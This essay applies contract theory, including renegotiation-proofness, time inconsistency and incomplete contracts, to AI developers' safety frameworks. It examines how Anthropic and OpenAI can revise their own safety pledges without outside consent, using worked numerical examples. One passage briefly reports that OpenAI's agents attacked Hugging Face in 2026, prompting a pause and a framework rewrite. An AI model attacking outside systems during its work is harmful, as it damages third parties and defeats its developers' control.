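# Renegotiation-proofness and the unilateral revision of AI developers' public safety pledges

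## What AI developers have pledged and how the pledges can be changed

In contract theory, the branch of economics that studies how people design agreements, an agreement is renegotiation-proof if there will be no later point when all its parties would prefer to replace it. Economists care about this because people have little reason to rely on a promise that everyone involved would gladly cancel when it comes due. The concept assumes at least two parties, each of whom can refuse a change.

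Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have made public safety promises to which that assumption does not apply. Each is a pledge, meaning a public statement of future conduct made to no particular party who could enforce it, and the company that made it can rewrite it.

### What a safety framework contains

Developers publish most of these pledges in a safety framework, a document that sets out which AI capabilities count as dangerous and what the developer will do when a model has them. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has the Preparedness Framework.

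Such documents are built from if-then commitments. If a model can do a certain dangerous thing, certain safeguards must be in place, and if they are missing, some activity must stop. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, covers three areas of capability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two thresholds in each, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if, equipped with tools, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI must then have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. At the Critical level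 it needs them during development, even if it never plans to release the model. Until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, it will "halt further development".

Even this clause leaves much to judgement. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group weighs test scores with all the other evidence in assessing whether a model has crossed a threshold, and it also assesses whether the safeguards suffice. Read literally, the halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, not until it has built them, though elsewhere in the document OpenAI requires them to be in place during development.

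In the 2025 edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic pledged to act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels if a model needed the stricter protections it calls ASL-3 and the company could not provide them immediately. It also pledged a narrower halt than OpenAI's: it would pause training of models of comparable or greater capability until the ASL-3 security standard was in place.

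### How the frameworks arose

Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 19 September 2023. OpenAI followed on 18 December with a "beta" version of its own framework, in which it credited other organisations for publishing RSPs and urged the rest of the industry to do something similar (OpenAI, 2023). Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That month, at an international AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish such frameworks and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their own thresholds. By the end of 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted twelve developers with a published framework.

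Much of this spread was imitation, which Anthropic intended. In an October 2024 announcement about the policy's first year, still on its RSP web page, Anthropic (2026) said it aimed to offer an example that others might draw on for their own policies. In footnotes to the second version of its policy, OpenAI traces two of its internal reports to Anthropic's RSP and its criteria for choosing risks partly to a framework by Meta.

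In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compared six arrangements for governing AI, including the EU's AI Act and American regulation of medical devices. He classed the leading laboratories' voluntary commitments as self-governance and rated them the weakest institutional design of the six, but included them because they are the mechanism actually operating on the most capable systems. Rost stresses that the ratings are one analyst's judgement, though his reason for including the commitments does not depend on the ratings.

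### The amendment procedures as written

Developers always intended these pledges to change. OpenAI called its framework a "living document" in 2023 and again in 2025, when it added that the framework "will be updated". Anthropic also calls its RSP a "living document". Both companies wrote down a procedure for making changes.

| Framework | Who proposes a change | Who approves it | How outsiders learn of it |
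|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, RSP version 2 (October 2024 to February 2026) | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy | The board of directors, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Anthropic posts the new version with a changelog |
| OpenAI, beta framework (2023) | The Preparedness team or any other team, with a written case that includes the evidence against | OpenAI's leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice; the board may reverse | The text requires records inside the company only |
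| OpenAI, version 2 (2025) | No named proposer | OpenAI's leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice; the board may reverse | A change log of "key changes" in the new version |

The bodies in the third column are all part of the company or its governance. At OpenAI, "leadership" means the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group and its chair, and it can decide without the group's participation; both versions state that the group cannot "filibuster". So the chief executive appoints the group that reviews a proposed change to the framework, and then decides on the change. Only OpenAI's own board can overturn that decision.

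The two OpenAI rows differ slightly. Under the beta text, a team that wanted a change had to draft the new wording and summarise the evidence on both sides. In version 2, the Safety Advisory Group simply "reviews proposed changes". This difference does not appear in the 2025 change log's entry on governance, which is headed as a clarification.

Under Anthropic's procedure, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees with a role in the company's governance, has only a consultative role in changes to the RSP. It has since gained the power to approve some decisions made under the policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the February 2026 rewrite, both the board and the LTBT must approve a decision to go ahead with a model when the decision rests partly on "marginal" risk, meaning the danger the model adds to what already exists. Version 3.2, from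 April 2026, gave the trustees the power to approve Anthropic's choice of external reviewers.

Anthropic discloses changes to its policy fairly fully. It logs them on its website and in the policy document, and a section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, covers the changes since the previous report. The company posted a "redline", a copy with every change marked, for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3. It posted none for version 3.0, which dropped its earlier commitment to pause. Anthropic describes that version as a comprehensive rewrite, and a redline comparing two largely different texts might not have helped readers much.

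Outsiders can usually see that a developer has changed its pledges, but they have no way to withhold consent. California now requires large developers to publish and justify material changes to their frameworks, but it does not require them to seek outsiders' agreement.

Anthropic took thirteen months to move from version 1.0 to version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Between 24 February and 8 July 2026, it put five versions into effect, the last of which was version 3.4 (Anthropic, 2026).

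There are reasonable arguments for keeping the documents easy to change. In 2023 OpenAI called its own risk levels "speculative" and promised to refine them, a fair description since hardly anyone had tried to measure such things before. Anthropic's first policy described predicting how far a model was from a dangerous threshold, but within a year the company found that its testing techniques could not do so with confidence. If the early documents could not be changed, developers would still be following their guesses from 2023. But developers can also use the power to correct mistakes to remove a rule that has become expensive, and the procedures in the table do not distinguish between the two uses.

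### Why the moment of choice matters

Economists use *ex ante* to mean before the events that a commitment was made to govern, and *ex post* to mean after them. For a safety framework, the ex ante stage is the period when no model has the dangerous capability, and the ex post stage begins when one does.

A plan can be the best one available when it is made but no longer the best when the time comes to carry it out. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave this problem, now known as time inconsistency, its classic treatment in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). Suppose a teacher announces an exam so that her students will study. Their studying is worth 10 to her, and the work of setting and marking the exam is worth −3. In September, announcing an exam and holding it is worth 10 − 3 = 7, whereas announcing no exam is worth 0 because nobody would study. By the morning of the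 exam the students have already studied, so she does better to cancel it and get 10 than to hold it and get 7. But students who can work this out in September will not study, and she ends up with 0.

By the day of the exam, the announcement has already had its effect on the students, so the teacher no longer has a reason to count that effect. Her goals are the same as in September, and nothing unforeseen has happened since. Kydland and Prescott made the same point about governments. A policymaker who picks the best action afresh at each date, taking what people have already done as given, ignores how their expectation of that action shaped what they did. Even a well-meaning and well-informed policymaker can therefore do worse than one bound by a rule.

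A safety framework is also meant to persuade others that the developer will follow it. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that its framework needed checks from inside and outside the company if citizens, officials and rival developers were to rely on OpenAI to follow it. If the pledge works, people soon trust the developer enough that employees join, officials hold back from regulating and rivals copy the commitments. The developer would lose from a halt only later, once it has a valuable model to halt, and by then it has already received much of the benefit.

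Unlike the teacher, who learns nothing between September and the exam, a developer learns a great deal between writing a threshold and reaching it. It may rewrite the rule because keeping it has become burdensome or because the rule turned out to be badly drawn, and the two can look the same from outside. Developers and their critics mostly argue about which reason explains a given revision.

OpenAI moved from the first stage to the second in the summer of 2026. On 7 August it paused internal work on Astra, its most capable model, until that work met stricter security controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 18 August the company announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. On 1 September it declared in *Path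 to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold in cybersecurity.

OpenAI announced its plan to rewrite the rule two weeks before it declared that a model had triggered it. This timing does not in itself make the revision a retreat, because OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. The controls it adopted that August were also demanding. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. Still, OpenAI was drafting the next rule when it knew which model the rule would apply to and what a halt would cost, and it had known neither in April 2025.

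### Breach, amendment, renegotiation and lapse

People who complain that a developer has "gone back on" a pledge may mean any of four different things.

A developer *breaches* a pledge when it departs from the text in force at the time. In October 2024 Anthropic reported several instances in which it had fallen short of its own policy, all of which it judged to pose minimal risk. In one, it completed a round of model evaluations three days after the policy's three-month deadline.

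A developer *amends* a pledge when it changes the text by the procedure that the text provides. Anthropic did this in the same announcement when it lengthened the interval from three months to six. A round of tests three days late under the old policy would have been nearly three months early under the new one. OpenAI also amended its framework in April 2025, when it stopped tracking persuasion, one of the four risk categories in the beta version. Someone who thinks persuasive AI is dangerous can call that decision wrong, but it did not break the framework. A developer can avoid ever breaching a pledge by amending it in time, so a clean compliance record is little evidence of how firm the commitments were. Because the developer makes the change alone, such an amendment is accurately called a unilateral revision.

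*Renegotiation* requires a counterparty, another party to the agreement who must consent to any change. A tenant who wants to leave a lease early, for example, needs the landlord's agreement, and the landlord can refuse or ask for two months' rent in exchange. An AI developer's safety framework has no counterparty who must consent to changes.

A pledge *lapses* when it ends by its own terms, with no change to the text. In July 2023, OpenAI and other companies made voluntary commitments at the White House that they intended to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. A term that sets out in advance when a commitment will loosen or end is a contingent clause. Readers can take it into account from the first day, unlike an amendment that nobody has yet thought of. A pledge also ends when the developer fulfils it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026)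 lists a goal of building an internal method for finding weaknesses in its safeguards, which the company recorded as complete on 6 October 2026 and removed from its list of current goals thirteen days later.

The theory of renegotiation-proofness concerns commitments changed by mutual agreement, but developers have made most changes to their safety frameworks unilaterally. In the theory, a commitment loses its force when both parties would agree to drop it, even though either could insist on keeping it. A safety framework lacks even that protection, because the developer can rewrite it without anyone else's consent. How much, then, can a framework commit its developer to?

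## Why an agreement that both sides would rewrite is not credible

A contract that a court would enforce can still fail to bind the people who signed it, because a court steps in only when one of them complains. If both would rather have a different contract, neither complains, and the terms they signed don't affect what happens.

A contract is renegotiation-proof if, at every moment between the signing and the last payment, whatever has happened by then, no other feasible contract would make one party expect to do better without making another expect to do worse. Each party judges by what he or she knows at that moment and considers only what is still to come, because costs already paid are the same under either contract.

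The definition of renegotiation-proofness covers even events that the parties never expect to see, because many contracts work by threat, and a threat deters nobody if both parties would withdraw it when the time came. A contract can meet the definition without being a good one. For example, a flat wage that gives a worker no reason to work meets it.

### A wage contract that does not last

Suppose an employer hires a worker for one project. The worker's utility from a wage of *w* is √*w*, so each extra unit of pay matters less to him than the one before, which makes him dislike risk. The employer cares only about her average profit. Making an effort lowers the worker's utility by 1. The project succeeds with probability 0.8 if he makes the effort and 0.4 if he does not. The employer sees the result but not the effort. The worker could get a utility of 2 elsewhere, so he will sign only if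 he expects at least 2 after subtracting the utility lost to effort.

Let *a* be the worker's utility from his wage on success and *b* his utility from his wage on failure. He makes the effort if 0.8*a* + 0.2*b* − 1 is at least 0.4*a* + 0.6*b*, so *a* must exceed *b* by at least 2.5. The employer has to pay him extra to bear risk, so she chooses the smallest gap that works. She also gives him no more than he needs to sign, so 0.8*a* + 0.2*b* = 3. The solution is *a* = 3.5 and *b* = 1. Squaring these gives wages of 12.25 on success and 1 on failure, so the expected wage is 10.

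Now suppose the worker has made the effort but nobody knows the result yet. His expected utility from the wages is 3. A flat wage of 9 would give him the same utility and save the employer 1, so she offers it and he accepts. (If he hesitated, a penny more would persuade him.) But a worker who foresees this offer will not make the effort, because he can collect the 9 anyway.

| Contract | Pay on success | Pay on failure | Expected pay if he makes the effort | His utility if he makes the effort | His utility if he does not |
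|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.25 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Flat wage of 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| Flat wage of 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

If the employer expects no effort, she will pay no more than the flat wage of 4. Say that success is worth 30 to her and failure nothing. With a contract that neither of them could change, her expected profit would be 24 − 10 = 14. With the flat wage, it is 12 − 4 = 8. The worker gets 2 either way, so the employer bears the whole loss of 6. This loss arises because she is free to make an offer that the worker would gladly accept.

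### Why effort becomes random

Fudenberg and Tirole (1990), in *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation in Agency Contracts*, analysed contracts that an employer and a worker can renegotiate after the worker has chosen his effort and before anyone sees the outcome. Earlier work had assumed that the parties could commit not to renegotiate. Fudenberg and Tirole found that when renegotiation is possible, the employer cannot get high effort with certainty.

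If the employer were sure that the worker had made the effort, she would replace his risky pay with a flat wage, and a worker who expected this would not make the effort. So any contract that induces effort must leave her in some doubt. Her doubt keeps her from rewriting the contract, because an offer generous enough to tempt a worker who made the effort would also tempt one who did not. In equilibrium the worker makes the effort only some of the time, and the contract lets him choose between safe and risky pay, which in this example are a flat 4, or 12.25 on success and 1 on failure. He takes the risky pay if he made the effort and the flat wage if he did not.

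In the working paper that preceded the article, Fudenberg and Tirole (1988) derive the highest probability of effort that such a contract can support. With the numbers above, it is two-thirds. To see why, suppose the employer thinks the worker made the effort with probability 0.9. She could raise the safe wage from 4 to 4.41. This makes the safe option more attractive to a worker who made no effort, so she can also make the risky option less risky, paying 11.90 on success and 1.44 on failure, without leading him to choose it. A worker who made the effort is as well off as before, but his expected pay falls from 10 to 9.81. The employer therefore saves 0.19 with probability 0.9 and loses 0.41 with probability 0.1, so she makes the offer. If the probability of effort were 0.6, the same offer would lose her money, and she would leave the contract unchanged.

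Adding a small amount of utility to the safe option costs the employer 4 per unit if the worker did not make the effort and saves her 2 per unit if he did. She therefore has no reason to rewrite the contract if the chance that he made the effort is at most two in three. At exactly two in three, she expects a profit of 12, compared with 8 from a flat wage and 14 from a binding contract.

Fudenberg and Tirole offer an explanation for why a worker would decide at random whether to work, which may seem strange, especially when the probability is the one that suits his employer. They suggest that workers may differ slightly in how much they dislike effort, in a way the employer cannot see. Those who mind it less always work and those who mind it more never do, so the employer is as uncertain about any one worker as if he had chosen at random.

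The employer could also get more effort by paying more. With square-root utility, a richer worker needs less insurance, so she has less to gain from rewriting his contract. If she left him with a utility of 3 instead of 2, the highest probability of effort would rise from two-thirds to three-quarters. In the example, the higher pay is worthwhile only if success is worth more than 135 to her.

Fudenberg and Tirole thought their result might explain why American executives had so much choice over how risky their pay was. In 1980, 83 of the 100 largest American corporations had plans that let executives choose when to cash in their stock options, and only 14 had plans that restricted the sale of shares. They called the fit a "casual impression", and firms have other reasons to prefer options.

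### Writing the later change into the first contract

The employer could reach the same result by signing a contract with only the risky pay and then, once the time for effort had passed, offering the flat wage of 4 to anyone who wanted it. Workers who had made no effort would switch. A contract that includes both options from the start gives the same effort, wages and profit, and leaves nothing to renegotiate.

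This is an instance of the renegotiation-proofness principle. If the parties can reach an outcome with a contract that they will later rewrite, they can also reach it with one that they will not rewrite. Suppose the employer signs contract A and both sides know that they will replace it with B. She could have offered B in the first place. The parties would not then replace B with some contract C, because C would have to be better for the employer and at least as good for the worker, whether or not he had made the effort. If such a contract existed, she would have offered it instead of B when she was replacing A.

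With this principle, economists need to compare only renegotiation-proof contracts to find the best that two parties can do when they are free to renegotiate. The parties still do worse than they would if they could not renegotiate, because the contract that paid 12.25 and 1 and got effort every time is not renegotiation-proof.

Fudenberg and Tirole point out that their proof depends heavily on the employer making the offers. The parties must also be able to foresee what they would later agree to and write it down in a form a court can apply. If they cannot, there may be good changes that the original agreement could not have included.

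Both the result and the proof depend on who makes the new offer. Wickelgren (2003), in *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation*, notes that Ma and Matthews later found that the original contract survives if the worker proposes the change. This may be because a worker who asks to exchange risky pay for a flat wage gives his employer some reason to suspect that he did not do the work.

Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz (2025) report in *Mediated Renegotiation* that courts generally refuse to enforce a clause forbidding renegotiation. They cite a 1919 New York case in which Judge Cardozo set one aside, remarking that "Those who make a contract, may unmake it." Even if a court were willing to enforce the clause, someone would have to bring a case, and neither party would want to. The parties could promise an outsider a large payment if they ever renegotiated, but they could also bribe the outsider to ignore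 the renegotiation.

Attar and colleagues propose a way around this problem that doesn't require banning renegotiation. The worker and the employer set up a mechanism, such as a program on a public blockchain, and the worker privately tells it if the employer makes a new offer. The mechanism then tosses a coin and, without telling the employer, makes his existing contract somewhat better or worse. He accepts her offer if the contract got worse, but if it got better he keeps it and she has to pay. On average, making the offer costs her more than it could save, so she never tries, and the worker always makes the effort. Their proof uses Fudenberg and Tirole's model and shows that the loss there depends on what kinds of contract the parties can write. The mechanism works only if the worker can report the offer in secret and the employer cannot change the terms by herself.

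### Why a good contract stops suiting the people who signed it

The employer and the worker chose their contract carefully and made no mistake. Dewatripont and Maskin (1990), in *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information*, give two reasons why parties to such a contract later want a different one. The parties may learn something they did not know when they signed, or one of them may do something that cannot be undone.

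Cancelling an exam is an example of an irreversible act. On the day of the exam, the pupils want to cancel it too, so giving them a right to refuse the cancellation would not save the exam.

Lending works in a similar way. Suppose a lender cannot tell good projects from bad ones, and both need a loan of 1 to start. A good project pays back more than 1 after a year. A bad project pays nothing after a year and needs another loan of 1, after which it pays, say, 1.5. A bad project therefore loses 0.5 in total, and the lender would like to announce that she never lends twice, so that people with bad projects stay away. But once the first loan has been spent, a second loan of 1 brings in 1.5, so both she and the borrower want it. Borrowers know this from the start, so the announcement does not deter them.

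Dewatripont and Maskin suggest that this may be why centralised economies kept unprofitable enterprises going. Where credit comes from many small lenders, the first lender may have no money left for a second loan, and a new lender knows too little about the project to offer one on good terms. The announcement that there will be no second loan is then credible because the lender cannot break it. However, this arrangement also discourages projects that are slow but profitable.

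New information can also lead both sides to rewrite a contract. A firm might buy insurance against a bad year from an insurer who can see how many people it employs but not how profitable it is. To stop profitable firms from claiming, the contract requires any firm that claims to employ inefficiently few people for two periods. A profitable firm would lose too much by cutting jobs, so only a struggling one claims. But after the first period, the insurer knows that the firm is struggling. The job cuts planned for the second period no longer help to tell the two kinds of firm apart, so both sides would rather drop them. Profitable firms that expect this have less to lose by pretending to be struggling.

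One remedy is to make employment hard to change once the firm has set it. Another is for the parties to choose not to monitor the firm's employment in the first period, which Dewatripont and Maskin prove works under certain conditions. An insurer who has learned nothing has no reason to reopen the contract. When the parties can renegotiate, more monitoring can therefore weaken a promise, contrary to the usual assumption.

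"Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics" (Hart and Tirole, 1988) studies how far renegotiation can undermine commitment in a long relationship between a seller and a buyer who alone knows what the goods are worth to him. In a simple example, a seller has a machine that lasts two years and costs her nothing to supply. The buyer values each year's use at either 3 or 1, with equal probability. If she could commit to a price, she would charge 6 for both years and never lower it. Half of all buyers would pay, so she would earn 3 on average, compared with 2 if she charged 2, which every buyer would accept.

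Suppose the buyer refuses. By the second year the seller has concluded that he values the machine at 1 a year, and both would now agree to a sale at 1. But a buyer who values it at 3 expects this. By waiting he could get the second year for 1 and gain 2, so he will pay no more than 4 at the start. The seller now earns 4 from half of her buyers and 1 from the rest, an average of 2.5.

A long-term contract does not help the seller if she and the buyer can renegotiate it. Hart and Tirole found that the outcome of the best such contract is closely related to the outcome when she can make no commitment about future prices at all. In the extreme case, which economists call the Coase conjecture, a seller who can cut her price very frequently ends up charging little more than the least keen buyer would pay.

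Brzustowski, Georgiadis-Harris and Szentes (2021) later softened this conclusion in *Smart Contracts and the Coase Conjecture*. They gave the seller more elaborate contracts, which she could keep or replace in each period, and found that her profit stays clearly above that floor no matter how patient the parties are. How much the freedom to rewrite weakens a long-term contract therefore depends on what the contract can contain.

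### What the parties can see and what a court can check

Economists call information *observable* if both parties have it, and *verifiable* if an outsider such as a court could establish it too. *Renegotiation-Proof Implementation and Time Preferences* (Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1992) credits the distinction to Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart. A contract can depend directly only on verifiable information, but renegotiation can respond to anything that both parties know.

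The result of the wage example can reverse if the employer can see whether the worker made the effort, even if she could not prove it in court. Suppose they sign the same contract, with 12.25 on success and 1 on failure. If he makes the effort, keeping the contract gives him a utility of 3 before the cost of effort, so she has to offer a flat wage of 9 to replace it. If he does not, the contract gives him only 2, and she offers a flat 4. Either way he ends up with a utility of 2, and a slightly larger reward for success would make effort the better choice. She now gets the effort for about 9 instead of 10. Renegotiation, which did harm when she had to guess what he had done, now lets her reward effort that no court could check.

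Observable information is not always enough, however. In Rubinstein and Wolinsky's example, a seller must spend 1.2 to produce an item before anyone knows whether the buyer will value it at 1 or 2. The two values are equally likely, so the item is worth 1.5 on average and should be produced. But the buyer can refuse to pay more than the item is worth to him. A fixed price of 1 brings in 1, and a fixed price of 2 brings in 2 half the time, so no fixed price covers the cost on average. Charging 0.9 when the buyer's value is 1 and 1.7 when it is 2 would bring in 1.3 on average. Both parties will know the buyer's value by the time of the sale, but a court will not.

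The parties could try to get round this with a contract in which each makes announcements and can challenge the other, and in which some moves lead to no sale. Without renegotiation, this works for a wide range of prices. But both would withdraw the threat of no sale, since the buyer always values the item more than the seller does. Rubinstein and Wolinsky show that ruling out every outcome that both parties would want to change leaves only contracts with a single fixed price, so the seller in the example does not produce the item.

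They regarded that conclusion as too strong because it assumes that renegotiating takes no time. If reaching a new agreement takes at least one period, and delay is costly, the parties can write a contract that uses a short delay as the threat instead of no sale. The delay would be over before they could agree to undo it. Under this more lenient test, nearly all the flexible prices become possible again. A small obstacle to renegotiating can therefore make a large difference to what the parties can promise, provided they cannot remove it.

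### When the freedom to rewrite is worth having

Dewatripont and Maskin give the strictest form of the case against renegotiation. If a contract can cover every eventuality, the freedom to change it later can only hurt the parties, because they could have written any improvement into the original. The weak point is the assumption that such a contract is possible.

*Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (Hart and Moore, 1985; journal article 1988) assumes that a buyer and seller cannot write a complete contract. The product's cost to the seller and value to the buyer may depend on input prices, exchange rates, a strike or a war. The parties can foresee some of these but not others, and they may not know how any of them will affect their own costs until they have worked together for a while. So they sign a contract with gaps and revise it when they know more.

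Suppose a buyer and a seller agree on a price of 10, with no payment if there is no sale, and a court can tell whether a sale took place but not who refused. If the item turns out to cost the seller 12 and to be worth 15 to the buyer, the seller will not deliver at 10, and they lose a gain of 3 unless the buyer raises the price to 12. If it turns out to cost 5 and be worth 8, the buyer will not pay 10, so the seller lowers the price to 8. Hart and Moore show that, with revisions, the sale takes place exactly when the item is worth at least what it costs.

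The freedom to renegotiate can also discourage worthwhile investment. Hart and Moore assume that nothing can stop the two parties from replacing their contract, and they show that this leaves the parties very little control over how the price will change. Suppose an item is worth 15, and the seller could spend 1 beforehand to cut her cost from 14 to 12. The spending would pay for itself, but the buyer only ever raises the price as far as her cost. He would pay 14 without the investment and 12 with it, so she would gain nothing from the lower cost and does not spend the money. These results hold when either party can deny having received a message from the other. The best contract is quite different if there is a public record of their messages.

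So whether the freedom to renegotiate makes the parties better off depends on how much they lose in incentives and how much they gain when something unforeseen happens. In the wage example, the freedom costs the employer 2 per project, the difference between 14 and 12. If one project in ten ran into something the contract had not provided for, she would want to keep the freedom only if rewriting the contract saved her more than 20 on that project.

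She can improve on that choice by writing into the contract every event that she can foresee and a court could recognise, so that she needs to rewrite it less often. When an event that the contract already covers occurs, the usual reason to reopen the contract is that the term has become a burden. Reopening it does the most harm if someone acted earlier because they expected the term to hold, as the worker did when he made the effort. If nobody relied on the term, the parties can drop it without weakening anyone's reason to act.

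## Pledges that no one else has the power to hold in place

In the wage example, the worker could refuse a new contract. Once he had made the effort, his employer could replace his risky pay only with something he liked at least as much, so she had to offer him 9. If she could have changed his wage without his consent, she would have paid him nothing. An AI developer can change its safety framework without anyone else's consent.

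Three quantities are enough to show why it matters whether anyone else can hold a developer to its pledge. Let *v* be the developer's gain from dropping the pledge once it starts to constrain the developer, and *u* the public's loss. Let *K* be the revision cost, which is what the developer loses by changing the pledge, such as trust, staff, customers or legal standing.

### The developer's gain, the public's loss and the cost of revising

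If the public were a single counterparty that could refuse the change or accept payment for it, the developer would pay up to *v* and the public would want at least *u*, so they would rewrite the pledge only if *v* exceeded *u*. *K* plays no part here, because a change that the public has agreed to should not reduce trust in the developer. A developer that decides alone drops the pledge whenever *v* exceeds *K*, however large the public's loss *u*.

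Suppose a developer would gain *v* = 30 by dropping a pledge to pause training, before a revision cost of *K* = 12, and the public would lose *u* = 50. The developer could not offer the public enough to win its consent, but it can act alone, so it drops the pledge for a net gain of 18.

If rivals would build an equally dangerous model anyway, the pause protects the public much less, and *u* might be only 5. Even a public with a veto would then agree to end the pause in return for compensation worth between 5 and 30. The developer acting alone also ends it, but gives the public nothing. The compensation could be money, but a public with a veto might instead have asked for outside testing of the new model, or for some of the developer's computing power to go to safety research.

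The revision cost can also be too high. With *K* = 40 and *u* = 5, the developer keeps the pause, because it would gain 30 by dropping it but lose 40. If the public could consent to the change, so that the developer lost no trust, ending the pause would leave the two sides better off by a combined 25.

| Public's loss (*u*) | Revision cost (*K*) | What a public with a veto would do | What the developer does alone |
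|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12 | Refuse | Drops the pledge |
| 5 | 12 | Agree, for a price between 5 and 30 | Drops the pledge and pays nothing |
| 5 | 40 | Agree, for a price between 5 and 30 | Keeps the pledge |
| 50 | 40 | Refuse | Keeps the pledge |

A pledge is revision-proof if the pledger, considered alone, would never later gain by changing it, after counting any losses the change would bring. Revision-proofness and renegotiation-proofness do not imply each other. The pledge in the first row would be renegotiation-proof if the public had a veto, but it is not revision-proof. The pledge in the third row is revision-proof, but both sides would gladly renegotiate it.

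If *K* equaled *u*, a developer acting alone would make the same choice as the two sides bargaining together. But nothing makes them equal, because the public's loss depends on what the model can do and who else is building one, and the revision cost depends on who notices the change and how much they mind.

The case for a veto also weakens if the public cannot accept payment. It would then refuse any change that left it worse off, including the one that would make it lose only 5, and the developer would lose 30 by continuing the pause. Without payment, a veto still gives a better result than a revision cost of 12 when the public would lose 50, because that is more than the developer loses from the pause, but it gives a worse result when the public would lose only 5.

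### What an informed audience should expect

A developer writing a pledge does not yet know how much it will lose by keeping it. Suppose *v* is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 60, and *K* is 12. The developer keeps the pledge only if *v* is 12 or less, which happens one time in five. People who know these numbers should treat the pledge as a one-in-five chance of a pause. If a guaranteed pause is worth 50 to them, the pledge is worth 10.

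Even that may be too generous, because a more capable model is likely to be both more profitable and more dangerous. If the public's loss is always twice the developer's gain, the public expects to lose 60 without any pause. The pledge holds only when *v* is at most 12, which happens one time in five. The public's loss in those cases would have averaged 12, so the pledge reduces its expected loss by 2.4. The developer pauses in a fifth of cases but prevents only a twenty-fifth of the expected harm, because it pauses only when the potential harm is smallest.

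The discount also affects the developer. Suppose it would get goodwill worth 40 for a pause that everyone was sure of, and proportionally less for a doubtful one. With *K* = 12, it gets 8. One time in five it keeps the pledge and forgoes 6 on average, and four times in five it drops the pledge and loses 12. Its average loss is 10.8, which is more than the goodwill it gets, so it would do better not to make the pledge. With *K* = 60, it would always keep the pledge, get 40 and forgo 30 on average, for a gain of 10. A developer with an informed audience therefore has a reason to increase what it would lose by changing its own pledges.

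That reason disappears if people take the weak pledge at face value. The developer would then get the full 40 at a cost of 10.8, leaving it better off than it would be with the firm pledge.

Revision costs that deter some changes but not others are normal elsewhere too. Barthélemy and Mengus (2024), in *Time-consistent implementation in macroeconomic games*, describe the commitment ability of governments as "neither infinite nor zero but intermediate". They find that in a large class of one-off economic games, a government needs only a little commitment ability to rule out self-fulfilling expectations and secure a single outcome. This result is less encouraging for a pause pledge, because the government in these games has to settle which of several possible outcomes people expect, whereas a developer has to give up a gain of 30. A revision cost of 12 is too small to make it do that.

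### Plans that a single decision-maker would restart

So far *K* has been a fixed number, but much of it depends on how people, including the developer, will behave after the developer changes a pledge. A decision-maker might hope to keep to a plan by resolving that a single lapse will ruin everything. Economists usually assess whether such a threat is believable by treating the decision-maker at each date as a separate player, who chooses once and takes the later players' choices as given.

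*A Computation Procedure for Reconsideration-Proof Equilibria* (Nozawa, 2015) includes an example that fits safety pledges well. In each period a player chooses a number *x* between 0 and 1, and its payoff is *x* minus twice the number it will choose in the next period. Here *x* can represent how far a developer loosens its safety practices. Loosening saves the developer money immediately, but staff and customers respond now to the loosening they expect in the next period.

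The developer gets 0 in every period if it never loosens, and 1 − 2 = −1 in every period if it always loosens fully. It would most like to loosen fully now and never again, which gives it 1 now and 0 afterwards, but in the next period it will want the same thing again.

One apparent solution is the rule "never loosen, but after any lapse loosen fully forever". A developer that lapsed would get at most −1 in every period from then on, so it has no reason to lapse. Economists call such a plan subgame-perfect, meaning that, whatever has happened so far, the player whose turn it is gains nothing by departing from the plan once.

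After a lapse, the plan gives the developer −1 in every period, whereas a fresh start that people believed in would give it 0. The developer alone decides, so it will announce the fresh start. If everyone expects that, a lapse gives the developer 1 with no later loss, and the threat no longer deters lapses.

Kocherlakota (1996), in *Reconsideration-proofness*, proposed a stricter test that excludes such threats. As Nozawa restates it, a plan must be subgame-perfect, the value of following it from then on must be the same after every possible history, and no other plan that meets these two conditions may offer a higher value. The values must be equal because, if one history led to a worse future than another, the decision-maker would switch to the better future on reaching the worse one.

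In the example, the highest value that passes the test is 0. A developer can achieve it by loosening half as much in each period as in the one before. Under this plan, a developer that has never loosened never does. If it lapses and loosens fully, it gains 1, but people expect it to loosen by ½ next time, so it immediately loses 2 × ½ = 1. In the following period it gains ½ and loses 2 × ¼ = ½. It therefore gains nothing by lapsing or by declaring a fresh start afterwards.

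The developer is deterred here because other people expect one loosening to lead to more. This deterrent does not require the developer to carry out a punishment that it would prefer to cancel. The developer can therefore still lose by revising its policy, even though it is free to start again, but only if a new version does not restore people's trust at once.

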